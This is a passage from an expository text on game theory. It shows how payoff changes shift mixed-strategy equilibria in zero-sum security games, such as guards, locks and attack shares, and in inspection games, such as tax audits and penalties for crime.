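For bonuses between −1 and 1, the opponent plays Rock a third of the time, Paper with probability (1 + t)/3 and Scissors with probability (1 − t)/3. When the bonus reaches 1, the opponent stops playing Scissors. Rock is then at least as good as Paper for the row player whatever the opponent does, so above that point the row player drops Paper and the probability of Rock jumps to 2/3. Above a bonus of 2, the row player always picks Rock. With a fee of more than 1, the row player never picks Rock.

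The row player's use of Rock thus changes in steps, separated by long stretches where changing the payoff doesn't affect how often Rock is played. Throughout the middle stretch, the value of the game to the row player still rises by a third of a point for each point of bonus. Someone who observed only the row player's choices in that stretch could mistake their constancy for indifference to the bonus.

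The result also holds for columns, with the direction reversed because the column player wants low payoffs. Adding the same positive amount to every payoff in a column never makes the column player more likely to choose it.

This guarantee does not hold for a single cell, where the slope of the value is pᵢqⱼ, which can fall as the payoff rises. If the prize for beating Scissors with Rock keeps growing, the opponent plays Scissors less and less, so the value rises more and more slowly and never reaches 1/3.

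### Changes of support

The formula for one cell assumes that both players use every option. If they don't, we can delete the unused rows and columns and apply the formula to the remaining table. Crawford notes that results derived for fully mixed equilibria apply locally in almost all games, until the set of options in use changes. He also notes that in almost all games, a fully mixed equilibrium requires both players to have the same number of options, so the reduced table is normally square.

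Large games normally need this reduction. When both players have many options and the payoffs are random, each player must leave a sizeable share of them unused, with probability zero, according to *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021). Raising a payoff in an unused column changes nothing, because it makes the column worse for the column player. Raising one in an unused row changes nothing until the row becomes good enough to use. In the game between the two colonels, for example, the third city could become slightly more valuable without attracting an attack.

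Probabilities can jump when the support changes. In the earlier example of the draw between Rock and Rock, as the row player's payoff from the draw rises from 0, both players keep choosing Rock a third of the time until the payoff reaches 3. Once it passes 3, the opponent stops playing Rock and plays Paper a third of the time and Scissors two thirds, while the row player still plays Rock with probability 1/3. The formula correctly gives r as zero up to that point, but it does not predict the jump.

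Probabilities can also change a lot while the support stays the same. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* gives a two-by-two example in which an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs moves the equilibrium substantially. This happens when the payoffs in the table hardly differ, so that D is tiny and r is huge. If a and d are 0, b is 0.02 and c is 0.01, the row player picks row 1 with probability 1/3. Raising c to 0.04 doubles that probability to 2/3, although the value rises only from about 0.007 to about 0.013. A game's value never changes by more than the largest change in any payoff, but the probabilities can change by much more.

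### Several equilibria

When the bonus for Rock is exactly 1, the row player can play Rock with any probability from 1/3 to 2/3 and still guarantee the value of the game, so there is no single answer to how the probability of Rock responds to a small change.

Having several equilibria causes fewer problems in zero-sum games than in other games. Every equilibrium has the same value, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other (*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, 2026). Each player's equilibrium strategies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that contains every mixture of its members. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) notes that games with a continuum of equilibria are exceptional. They would occur with probability zero if the payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous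 distribution.

However, payoffs that people write down are not random, and they often contain ties. If an attacker can reach the same target by two routes with identical payoffs against every placement of the guard, the equilibrium determines only the combined probability of the two routes, which the attacker can divide between them in any way.

The whole-row result holds even in these cases. Let p be any optimal mix with bonus t, and p′ any optimal mix with a larger bonus t′. Since p is at least as good as p′ with the smaller bonus,

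g(p) + t pᵢ ≥ g(p′) + t p′ᵢ.

Since p′ is at least as good as p with the larger one,

g(p′) + t′ p′ᵢ ≥ g(p) + t′ pᵢ.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves (t′ − t)(p′ᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ 0, so p′ᵢ cannot be smaller than pᵢ.

### Why methods based on complementarity do not apply

Monotone comparative statics is a general economic theory for predicting the direction in which choices move. When applied to games, it relies on strategic complementarities, which means that each player's choices can be ranked from low to high and that when one player moves up, the others want to move up too. For example, when one of two firms raises its price, the other often has more reason to raise its own. If an outside change gives every player a reason to go higher, the equilibrium also goes higher, because the players' reactions to one another reinforce the direct effect of the change.

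The theory long had trouble with mixed strategies because it required the choices to form a lattice, in which any two choices have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Mixed strategies often don't form one. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no decisions. One lottery picks "yes to both" or "no to both", and another picks "yes to the first only" or "yes to the second only", each with equal probability. Two different lotteries lie just below both of these, and neither ranks above the other, so there is no greatest lower bound.

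Che and colleagues show that a much weaker condition is enough. It requires only that any two choices have at least one minimal upper bound and at least one maximal lower bound. They use it to describe how the set of mixed equilibria moves in games with complementarities. They show that the highest and lowest pure-strategy equilibria in these games bound all the mixed ones, so when both bounds move up, the whole set moves up too.

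This extension drops the lattice requirement but still requires complementarities, which these games lack. Suppose target 1 is the "high" choice for both players in the two-target game. More attacks on target 1 make the defender want to guard it more, but more guarding makes the attacker want to attack it less. Relabelling the defender's options reverses both relationships, so one of them still violates complementarity.

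A game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed cannot meet the conditions that Che and colleagues set, however we order the options, because those conditions guarantee at least one equilibrium in pure strategies. It also has no pure equilibria to bound the mixed one.

Escobar (2024), in *Comparative statics in strategic form games*, introduces a dominance condition under which a change in payoffs raises the equilibrium even without complementarity. He applies it to contests and to Cournot games, where players decide how much effort to spend or how much to produce. An attacker's choice among several targets has no such natural scale. The whole-row result needs neither a scale nor complementarity, because its proof compares only the payoffs that the row player can guarantee, which do not depend on how the opponent responds.

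## Ways of hardening a target and the attacker's response to each

In a large payoff table, predicting how one changed payoff will shift the players' choices usually requires solving the whole game. Prediction is easier in security games because a guard changes the outcome only at the target where it stands. The attack shares therefore depend only on the guard effects. Some kinds of hardening reduce a target's guard effect, and others increase it.

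### Many targets and one guard

Attackers can exploit predictable placements of police officers, dog teams and checkpoints, according to *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009). The paper mentions a system at Los Angeles International Airport that randomises these placements. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) analyses the equilibria of security games.

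One guard can stand at any of n targets. The attacker gets uᵢ from attacking target i if it is unguarded and cᵢ if it is guarded. The guard effect, gᵢ = uᵢ − cᵢ, is positive at every target. The guard is at target i with probability qᵢ, and the target's attack share is pᵢ. We assume for now that qᵢ and pᵢ are positive at every target.

An attack on target i has an expected payoff of uᵢ − qᵢgᵢ. The attacker is indifferent only if this equals the value v at every target, so

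qᵢ = (uᵢ − v)/gᵢ.

With one guard, these probabilities add up to 1, which gives

v = (u₁/g₁ + … + uₙ/gₙ − 1)/(1/g₁ + … + 1/gₙ).

The attack shares follow from the defender's indifference. Posting the guard at target i lowers the expected loss by pᵢgᵢ. If this saving were smaller at one target than at another, the guard would never stand there. The saving must therefore be the same everywhere, so the attack shares are proportional to 1/gᵢ:

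pᵢ = (1/gᵢ)/(1/g₁ + … + 1/gₙ).

In the two-target game, the guard effects are 10 and 4, so the attack shares are in the ratio 1/10 to 1/4, which gives 2/7 and 5/7 as before. We can now add a third target worth 5 to the attacker when unguarded and 0 when guarded.

| | Unguarded | Guarded | Guard effect | Attack share | Guarding probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2/11 | 6/11 |
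| Target 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5/11 | 4/11 |
| Target 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4/11 | 1/11 |

The value of the game is 50/11, or about 4.55. Target 1 is worth the most, and the attacker chooses it least often because a guard makes the most difference there.

If the defender hires a second guard, the guarding probabilities rise to 8/11, 9/11 and 5/11, which add up to 2 instead of 1, and the value of the game falls by 40 per cent to 30/11. The attack shares do not change, because their formula does not include the number of guards.

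### Which targets are in play

Some targets are not worth attacking even when they are unguarded. With one guard, we can find the targets that are worth attacking by ranking them all by unguarded payoff and adding them one at a time, highest first. We stop when the next target's unguarded payoff is no higher than the value of the game with the targets already included. With target 1 alone, the guard never leaves it and the value is 0. Target 2 has an unguarded payoff of 6, so we add it, and the value rises to 30/7. Target 3 has an unguarded payoff of 5, which is more than 30/7, so we add it too. We would leave out a fourth target with an unguarded payoff of 4, because the attacker can expect about 4.55 from the first three.

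Applying the formulas to a target that is not in play gives impossible probabilities. If target 1 in the two-target game were worth only 1 when unguarded, its guarding probability would be −1/5. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) derives formulas for a related game in which the defender moves first, along with constraints on rewards and costs that keep the probabilities feasible.

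Korzhyk and colleagues prove that both players' equilibrium strategies are unique unless some target's guarded or unguarded payoff equals the value of the game. In one of their examples, two targets are each worth 3 to the attacker when unguarded and 1 when guarded, and a third is worth 2 and 0. The single guard divides its time equally between the first two, so an attack on any of the three has an expected payoff of 2. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks the first two equally often and can attack the third at any rate from never to as often as each of the others.

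### A better lock, a better guard and a fixed cost

We can now compare three ways of hardening a target.

- A better lock lowers the payoff from attacking the target while it is unguarded, which makes the guard effect smaller.
- A better guard lowers the payoff from attacking the target while it is guarded, which makes the guard effect larger.
- A fixed cost lowers both payoffs by the same amount, which leaves the guard effect as it was. An example is a longer approach that the attacker has to cover whether or not a guard is there.

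As long as the same targets stay in play, a better lock therefore raises the target's attack share, a better guard lowers it, and a fixed cost does not change it. The table applies each change separately to the two-target game and shows the attack share and guarding probability of the changed target.

| Change | Unguarded and guarded payoffs | Attack share | Guarding probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
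| Target 1, no change | 10 and 0 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 4.29 |
| Better lock at target 1 | 4 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 3.00 |
| Even better lock at target 1 | 2 and 0 | up to 0.667 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Best lock at target 1 | below 2, and 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Fixed cost of 4 at target 1 | 6 and −4 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 3.14 |
| Fixed cost of 8 at target 1 | 2 and −8 | up to 0.286 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Fixed cost above 8 at target 1 | below 2, and below −8 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
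| Target 2, no change | 6 and 2 | 0.714 | 0.429 | 4.29 |
| Better guard at target 2 | 6 and 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 3.75 |

The lock cuts target 1's unguarded payoff from 10 to 4, so the guard effect is now 4 at both targets. If the attacker kept the old shares, posting the guard at target 1 would save the defender 0.286 × 4, or 1.14, and posting it at target 2 would save 0.714 × 4, or 2.86, so the defender would always guard target 2. The attacker would then switch to target 1, where an attack would pay 4 instead of 2. The players reach equilibrium only when the attacker divides the attacks equally, because the guard then saves the same amount at either target.

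When the lock cuts target 1's payoff to 2, the guard stops visiting it. Attacking it then yields the same payoff as attacking target 2, which is always guarded, so any attack share on target 1 from 0 to 0.667 is an equilibrium. Above 0.667, the defender would want to send the guard back to target 1. At any lower payoff, target 2 is the better choice even though it is guarded, so all attacks go there. As the lock improves, target 1's attack share therefore rises to two thirds, then drops to zero once the payoff falls below 2.

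The better guard at target 2 reduces attacks there, as expected, but the probability that the guard is at target 2 also drops, from 0.429 to 0.375. The defender can now protect target 2 with less of the guard's time and spend the rest at target 1. Target 2's share of attacks falls only from 0.714 to 0.625, whereas it would have fallen to zero if the defender had not changed how the guard's time was divided.

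A fixed cost of attacking target 1 lowers every payoff in that row by the same amount, so the earlier result applies. Each extra unit of cost lowers the probability of guarding target 1 by 1/14 and the value of the game by 2/7. The attacker keeps attacking target 1 with the same probability until the cost reaches 8, and above that stops attacking it. The game is zero-sum only if the defender counts the attacker's cost as a gain. The probabilities would be the same if the defender did not, because the cost does not depend on where the guard stands.

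### Improvements that change both payoffs

Many real improvements lower both payoffs, but by different amounts. The attack share rises if the unguarded payoff drops more, because this shrinks the guard effect, and falls if the guarded payoff drops more.

Suppose a lock defeats half of all attempts, whether or not a guard is present. It halves both payoffs and therefore the difference between them, so the attack share rises. *Bilateral Conflict* (Holt and Palfrey, 2022) analyses a zero-sum game with two methods of attack, each with a matching defence. The first method yields a payoff of 6 against its matching defence and 12 against the other, while the second yields 4 and 7.

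| Payoffs of the first method | Its share of attacks | Probability of the matching defence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 12 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 6.67 |
| 2 and 8 (4 less in each case) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 5.33 |
| 3 and 6 (half as much in each case) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 5.00 |

Holt and Palfrey present these changes in reverse, as improvements to the attack. They call it unintuitive that an attacker can use an attack just as often, or even less often, after it becomes more effective. They explain that the defender guards against the improved attack more often.

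The same formulas apply when a government divides a budget among several sites instead of moving a guard at random, if each extra unit of spending lowers the attacker's payoff at a site by a constant amount. Here qᵢ is site i's share of the budget. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) studies how to divide scarce defences among independent sites. Holt and Palfrey report that his two-site model has a divisible defence, and that he also finds that the effects of changing its effectiveness "may at first seem to be counterintuitive".

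Powell also considers border defence and intelligence work, which protect every site at once when they succeed. In the security game, a measure that stops the same fraction of attacks at every target multiplies all the payoffs by the same factor, so the attack shares and guarding probabilities stay the same. If the measure stops a fifth of attacks, the game's value falls by a fifth.

### Targets that come into play

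Hardening one target lowers the value of the game, which can make other targets worth attacking for the first time. Suppose we add a third target to the two-target game, with a payoff of 4 when unguarded and 0 when guarded. At first the attacker ignores it, because attacking either of the other two yields 4.29. The table shows how the share of attacks on each target changes as stronger locks reduce target 1's unguarded payoff.

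| Target 1's unguarded payoff | Attack share of target 1 | Attack share of target 2 | Attack share of target 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0 | 4.29 |
| Just above 8 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Just below 8 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.222 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.33 |
| Just above 3 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 3.00 |
| Below 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 3.00 |

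As target 1's unguarded payoff falls, its share of the attacks rises at first. When the payoff drops below 8, the value of the game drops below 4 and the attacker starts attacking target 3. Target 3 immediately takes two fifths of the attacks, drawn from the other two targets in proportion to their shares. Target 1's share then rises again until its payoff reaches 3, when the attacker stops attacking it.

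The surprising prediction therefore holds only while the attacker keeps to the same set of targets. If the defender cut target 1's payoff from 10 to 7, its attack share would fall from 0.286 to 0.222, as common sense suggests, because a previously ignored target would become worth attacking. To predict whether a large cut will raise or lower a target's attack share, the defender needs to know about the targets the attacker currently ignores as well as those under attack.

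### Tours and simultaneous attacks

The formula for attack shares assumes that the guard can go to any single target. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that air marshals cannot do this, because they fly tours that must return to the starting point. A marshal who protects an outbound flight also protects the flight back, so the two flights are guarded with the same probability.

Hardening one flight can then shift attacks to the other. Suppose one tour covers an outbound flight that gives the attacker 10 when unguarded and a return flight that gives 9. Both give 0 when guarded. The marshal's only alternative is to protect a third flight with the payoffs of target 2. The return flight is always a slightly worse choice than the outbound one, so the attacker ignores it and the game works like the original two-target game. If stronger cockpit doors cut the outbound flight's payoff to 8, the attacker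 switches to the return flight, and the outbound flight's attack share falls from 0.286 to zero. The tour's total share still rises to 0.308, because its best target now has a guard effect of 9 instead of 10.

The formula also assumes that the attacker hits one target at a time. Korzhyk and colleagues extend the model to attackers who can strike several targets at once. They show that multiplying each target's attack probability by the number of strikes gives an equilibrium with the same guarding probabilities, provided that none of the multiplied probabilities exceeds 1. In the first three-target example, an attacker with two strikes hits the targets with probabilities 4/11, 10/11 and 8/11, which are double the single-strike probabilities, so each target's share of the attacks is unchanged.

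In the two-target game, this would require hitting target 2 with probability 10/7, which is impossible. An attacker with two strikes hits both targets every time, and the guard stays at target 1, where it saves more. A modest improvement to either target therefore cannot change the attack shares.

### When the guards do not move

The attacks shift towards the hardened target only because the guard moves away from it. If the guard's probability of being at target 1 is fixed at 4/7, perhaps by a long-term contract, even a slight hardening of target 1 sends every attack to target 2. The attacker still expects 4.29 there, so the defender gains nothing from the hardening unless it moves some of the guard's time to target 2.

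The hardened target also does not attract a larger share of attacks if the defender moves the guard only part of the way. With a lock that lowers target 1's unguarded payoff to 4, the defender should guard target 1 with probability 0.25. If the defender reduces the probability from 0.571 only to 0.4, the attacker expects 2.4 from target 1 and 3.6 from target 2, and so still avoids target 1. Attack records from just after a target is hardened might therefore show attacks moving away from it, even if the model correctly predicts a larger attack share once the defender has finished adjusting.

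The defender must also have fewer guards than targets. With a guard for each target, the defender would always guard both, and the attacker would always choose target 2, where a guarded attack yields 2 rather than the 0 it yields at target 1. A better lock at target 1 would make no difference, because the defender would have no reason to move a guard.

### Why a larger attack share can accompany a successful defence

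Hardening never raises the value of a zero-sum game to the attacker. If the defender keeps the old guarding probabilities, the attacker's expected payoff is no higher at any target than before, so the attacker cannot expect more than the old value. Adjusting the probabilities optimally can only lower this or leave it unchanged. The value stays the same, for example, when the defender hardens a target that the attacker already ignores.

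As in the tennis example, the attack share is a poor guide to how much the defender gains. Suppose the defender can lower either of target 2's payoffs by 2 points. A better lock, which lowers the unguarded payoff from 6 to 4, raises target 2's attack share from 0.714 to 0.833 and reduces the value of the game from 4.29 to 3.33. A better guard, which lowers the guarded payoff from 2 to 0, reduces the attack share to 0.625 but the value only to 3.75. A defender who wanted fewer attacks on target 2 would therefore choose the better guard and lose more on average than with the better lock.

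The expected loss at the hardened target can also rise. In the original game, attacks on target 1 account for 0.286 × 4.29, or 1.22, of the defender's expected loss. After the lock lowers target 1's unguarded payoff to 4, they account for 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. The expected loss at target 2 falls from 3.06 to 1.5, so the total is much lower. If the targets have different owners who share a guard, the owner of target 1 would pay for the lock and suffer larger losses, while the other owner's losses would fall by more than the total does.

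The guarantee that hardening never helps the attacker depends on the game being zero-sum. *Attack and interception in networks* (2023) describes a non-zero-sum game in which an attacker reaches targets along paths through a network. Raising a target's value in this game can strictly lower the attacker's equilibrium payoff, so hardening that lowers the value again could help the attacker.

### What the attacker can observe

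So far, both players have chosen without seeing the other's choice, but real attackers often watch a target first. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. Here, the defender commits to the guarding probabilities. The attacker learns them by surveillance but does not know where the guard will be on the day of the attack. Korzhyk and colleagues note that two systems in use at the time relied on this model: ARMOR, which scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS, which assigned US air marshals to flights.

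In a zero-sum game, the defender should commit to the same guarding probabilities as before. An attacker who knows them will choose the target that has the highest expected payoff, so the defender wants to make that payoff as low as possible, which the equilibrium strategy already does. The probabilities and values calculated above therefore hold whether or not the attacker can observe the defender's strategy.

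The attacker is indifferent between the targets in play, so the attack shares are fixed only while the defender can still change the guarding probabilities. Once the defender has committed, the attacker can divide the attacks among those targets in any way.

The standard Stackelberg solution assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets chooses the one that is best for the defender. In a zero-sum game, this assumption does not determine which target is attacked, because the defender's expected loss is also the same at each of those targets. The prediction that a better lock increases a target's share of attacks therefore applies to attackers who cannot observe the guarding probabilities. If attackers can observe them, the model predicts only that the guard will visit the target less often and that the attacker will gain less overall.

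The defender can steer an observant attacker with only a small increase in expected loss. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a defender can usually break the attacker's indifference by changing the guarding probabilities slightly. After the lock lowers target 1's unguarded payoff to 4, the defender guards it with probability 0.25 and either attack yields 3. Reducing this probability to 0.24 makes target 1 yield 3.04 and target 2 yield 2.96, so every attack goes to target 1. Raising it to 0.26 sends every attack to target 2. Either change increases the defender's expected loss by 0.04, so a defender with even a slight preference about where attacks fall could move target 1's share of attacks to 0 or 1.

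Suppose instead that the attacker can see where the guard is. In the original game, the defender guards target 1, because it would lose 10 by leaving that target open, and the attacker takes 6 from target 2. Once the lock reduces target 1's unguarded payoff to 4, the defender moves the guard to target 2 and the attacker takes 4 from target 1. Neither player randomises in either case. Hardening target 1 raises its attack share from 0 to 1 but still reduces the defender's loss from 6 to 4.

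## When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

In a zero-sum game, one number in each cell of the payoff table gives both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. In practice the two often differ. A thief may get very little for a laptop whose contents took its owner years to write. Hardening can then lower the thief's gain without lowering the owner's loss, or the other way round. We need a separate payoff table for each player to work out the attacker's response.

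### Two payoff tables

The attacker's table is the one we have used so far. The defender's table lists the damage from each outcome and initially has the same numbers.

Each player's payoffs still determine the opponent's probabilities. The attacker's table determines how often the defender guards each target, and the damage table determines the share of attacks each target receives. Crawford showed that changing one player's payoffs changes only the opponent's probabilities, as long as both supports stay the same.

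In the zero-sum game, a lock cut the payoff for attacking target 1 when it was unguarded from 10 to 4. Target 1's share of attacks rose from 2/7 to 1/2, and the probability that it was guarded fell from 4/7 to 1/4. Separate payoff tables for the attacker and the defender show that these two changes have different causes.

| What falls from 10 to 4 at target 1 | Attack share | Guarding probability | Attacker's expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
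|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/7 | 4/7 | 30/7 | 30/7 |
| The attacker's gain | 2/7 | 1/4 | 3 | 30/7 |
| The damage | 1/2 | 4/7 | 30/7 | 3 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3 | 3 |

If owners could disable stolen laptops remotely, the thief's gain might fall, but the owner would still have lost the laptop. The attacker is now indifferent when 4 − 4q = 2 + 4q, so the guarding probability q falls to 1/4. The attack share stays the same because the defender's condition has not changed.

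The defender gains nothing from this hardening. Moving the guard reduces the expected loss at target 2 from 3.06 to 2.14 but raises it at target 1 from 1.22 to 2.14, because attacks there do as much damage as before and the guard is there less often.

If the owner kept a backup of the files, the damage might fall without reducing the attacker's gain. The defender is now indifferent when 6 − 6p = 2 + 2p, so the attack share p rises to 1/2. The guard stays where it was, and the defender's expected loss falls to 3. The shift of attacks towards the hardened target is therefore due entirely to the lower damage.

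With more than two targets and one guard, the attack shares are inversely proportional to the damage the guard prevents at each target. The guard effect, which measures the difference that guarding a target makes to the attacker, still helps determine the guarding probabilities but no longer affects the attack shares.

A large enough cut in the attacker's gain does help the defender. If the unguarded gain at target 1 falls below 2, the attacker always prefers target 2, so the guard stays there and the expected loss drops from 4.29 to 2. A defender who gradually made target 1 less rewarding to the attacker would see no benefit until that point.

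### A cautious player may not follow

In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium mix also protects a player who fears being outguessed. With two tables, it may not.

Suppose that only the damage at target 1 has fallen. In equilibrium, the attacker now chooses target 1 with probability 1/2, which yields an expected gain of 30/7 if the defender also guards with the equilibrium probabilities. If the defender always guards target 1, the attacker's expected gain is only 3. The old probability of 2/7 still guarantees 30/7 whatever the defender does, so a cautious attacker would keep it. Similarly, when only the attacker's gain has fallen, a cautious defender would keep guarding target 1 with probability 4/7, which limits the expected loss to 30/7. The new equilibrium probability of 1/4 doesn't lower the expected loss in equilibrium, and it raises the loss to 7.5 if the attacker always chooses target 1.

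*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) reviews earlier work on games like this, where cautious play yields as much as equilibrium play. Harsanyi called them "unprofitable" games and argued that rational players would choose the cautious strategy. Aumann wrote that it was hard to see why players would use their equilibrium strategies in such games. So even in theory, the prediction that attackers will move towards a target where they do less damage is weaker than the corresponding prediction for zero-sum games.

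### Players who like or dislike randomising

Crawford finds that the separation between the two tables survives if both players dislike randomising but fails if both like it. The opponent's preferences explain why. An ordinary defender is willing to guard with any probability at one particular attack share, but a defender who likes to vary the guard's post has a single preferred guarding probability for each attack share. When the attacker's gain at target 1 falls, the guarding probability generally has to change, and this defender will change it only if the attack share changes too.

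### The inspection game

A long dispute about whether punishment deters crime also rests on the separation of the two tables. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker suggested combining the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible probability of catching offenders. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) instead treats crime as a game between criminals and the police. According to the summary in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002), Tsebelis argues that heavier penalties lead to less enforcement and leave the amount of crime unchanged.

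Games of this kind are known as inspection games. Open Yale Courses uses one between a taxpayer and an auditor to examine the effect of a heavier penalty for cheating. In a simple example, a taxpayer owes 20 and can pay or cheat. The tax authority can audit at a cost of 5, and an audit always detects cheating. A taxpayer caught cheating pays the 20 plus a fine, and the fine goes to the treasury, not the authority.

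The taxpayer is indifferent between cheating and paying when the probability of escaping an audit times the 20 saved equals the probability of an audit times the fine. The authority is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when an audit recovers its cost of 5 on average. Since auditing a cheat recovers 20, this happens when a quarter of taxpayers cheat.

| Fine | Probability of an audit | Probability of cheating | Authority's expected loss |
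|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5 |
| 60 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5 |
| 180 | 1/10 | 1/4 | 5 |

A heavier fine reduces auditing and leaves cheating unchanged. Halving the cost of an audit lowers cheating to one in eight taxpayers, the rate at which the authority is indifferent between auditing and not auditing, and the authority audits as often as before.

The result depends on who receives the fine. If the authority kept it, the fine would appear in both players' tables, as every payoff does in a zero-sum game. A fine of 20 would then make each detected cheat worth 40 to the authority and lower the probability of cheating to 1/8, and a fine of 60 would lower it to 1/16.

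The model suggests that governments should reduce crime by changing police incentives, but this may not work reliably either. In the model of *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), a police officer divides time between patrolling and investigating, while civilians choose whether to produce or steal. Stronger incentives for the officer reduce crime at first but increase it beyond some point.

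### Objections to the penalty result

In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) object that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. Suppose the tax authority can announce an audit rate and keep to it. With a fine of 20, a rate just above 1/2 stops all cheating at a cost of about 2.50 per taxpayer, half the loss in the original game. With a fine of 60, a rate just above 1/4 is enough, and the cost falls to about 1.25.

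The fine can also determine whether anyone cheats. If an audit costs 50 instead of 5, deterring cheats with a fine of 20 costs 25 per taxpayer, which is more than the tax at stake, so the authority does better to let everyone cheat. A fine of 60 reduces that cost to 12.50, and the authority does better to stop all cheating.

This objection is strong when the defender can make a credible announcement. Osborne and Rubinstein pointed out that tax authorities want taxpayers to know their policy. But keeping to an announced policy may be difficult, because once nobody cheats, every audit is a waste of money. To test the other objections, Franckx assumes that his enforcement agency cannot commit itself to a policy.

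In the two-target game, lowering only the attacker's gain is worthless without commitment but helps a defender who can commit. After the gain falls to 4, visibly guarding target 1 with a probability just above 1/4 sends every attack to target 2 and reduces the defender's expected loss from 4.29 to about 3. If only the damage has fallen, the defender would rather be attacked at target 1, and guarding it with a probability just below 4/7 sends every attack there, for an expected loss of about 1.71.

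Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also object that the argument allows only all-or-nothing choices. In their analysis, players who can choose any level of crime or enforcement reach a pure-strategy equilibrium that penalties affect. In a passage that Franckx quotes, they compare this to buying apples. When the price falls, someone who must buy 50 apples or none may still buy none, but someone who can buy them one at a time might buy two or three.

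Tsebelis's critics argue that even with all-or-nothing choices, the result holds only for small changes in payoffs, because large ones alter which options the players use. According to Franckx, Tsebelis replied in 1993 with a credible model in which large changes in penalties also have no effect, and he attributed his critics' results to their non-linear payoff functions.

Franckx's own model partly reconciles them. A firm chooses among several levels of spending on compliance, for example on pollution control, and each level short of full compliance carries its own fine. Suppose the levels are 10, 4 and 0. An inspection costs the agency 5. It is worth 10 to the agency if the firm has spent nothing, 2 if the firm has spent 4, and nothing if the firm has fully complied. Franckx's formulas give the following results.

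| Fine for spending 4 | Fine for spending 0 | Probability of inspection | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 1/2 | Spends 10 half the time and 0 half the time |
| 30 | 40 | 1/4 | Spends 10 half the time and 0 half the time |
| 5 | 20 | 4/15 | Spends 4 five eighths of the time and 0 otherwise |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | Always spends 0 |

Doubling both fines affects only the inspections, as Tsebelis argued. Lowering only the fine for partial compliance changes which levels of compliance the firm mixes between. With the lowest fines, the firm prefers to spend nothing and pay the fine every time. The fines therefore determine which options the firm uses, and the agency's costs and benefits determine how often it uses each.

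Weissing and Ostrom (1991) conclude that the argument holds only in some cases. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) breaks the payoffs in Tsebelis's game into their components, reconstructs them from empirical studies, and finds that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *Audit Games* (2013) adds punishment to a standard security game and studies how an organisation such as a hospital or bank should choose both its punishments and its allocation of audits.

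### Improvements that make a player worse off

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, call a game strictly competitive if, whenever one player prefers one outcome to another, the other player has the opposite preference. If such a game has an equilibrium, raising some of a player's payoffs cannot leave that player worse off in equilibrium, as long as the game stays strictly competitive. A player also cannot benefit from losing an option. Osborne and Rubinstein ask students to find a counterexample to each claim among games that are not strictly competitive.

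In a game in Rasmusen (2005), a government decides whether to give aid to a pauper, who decides whether to work or loaf. The government wants to help only a pauper who works.

| | Aid | No aid |
|---|---|---|
| Pauper works | Government 3, pauper 2 | Government −1, pauper 1 |
| Pauper loafs | Government −1, pauper 3 | Government 0, pauper 0 |

In equilibrium, the pauper works a fifth of the time, the government gives aid half the time, and the pauper expects a payoff of 1.5. If the payoff from loafing with aid rises from 3 to 4, the pauper still works a fifth of the time, but the government gives aid only a third of the time and the pauper's expected payoff falls to 1.33. If the pauper cannot loaf, the government always gives aid and the pauper gets 2.

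Hardening can hurt a defender in the same way. Suppose the attacker has the original payoffs in the two-target game, but the damage to the defender is 4 at target 1 if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded, and 20 at target 2 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. The attacker might be a thief who prefers cash, where target 1 is a till and target 2 is a server room. The guard prevents damage of 4 at target 1 and 10 at target 2, so the attack shares are 5/7 and 2/7, and the defender's expected loss is 5.71.

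The defender now reduces the unguarded damage at target 2, the server room, from 20 to 14. The guard then prevents damage of 4 at either target, so the attacker divides the attacks equally between them. The expected loss rises to 7 because more of the attacks now go to the server room, where even a guarded attack does more damage than any attack on the till. This could not happen in a zero-sum game, because the attacker would not attack a till that yielded less than the guarded server room.

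Commitment removes the problem here too. If the defender visibly guarded the till slightly less than four sevenths of the time, the attacker would always choose the till, and the defender would lose about 1.71 both before and after the improvement.

### Harmless departures from zero-sum

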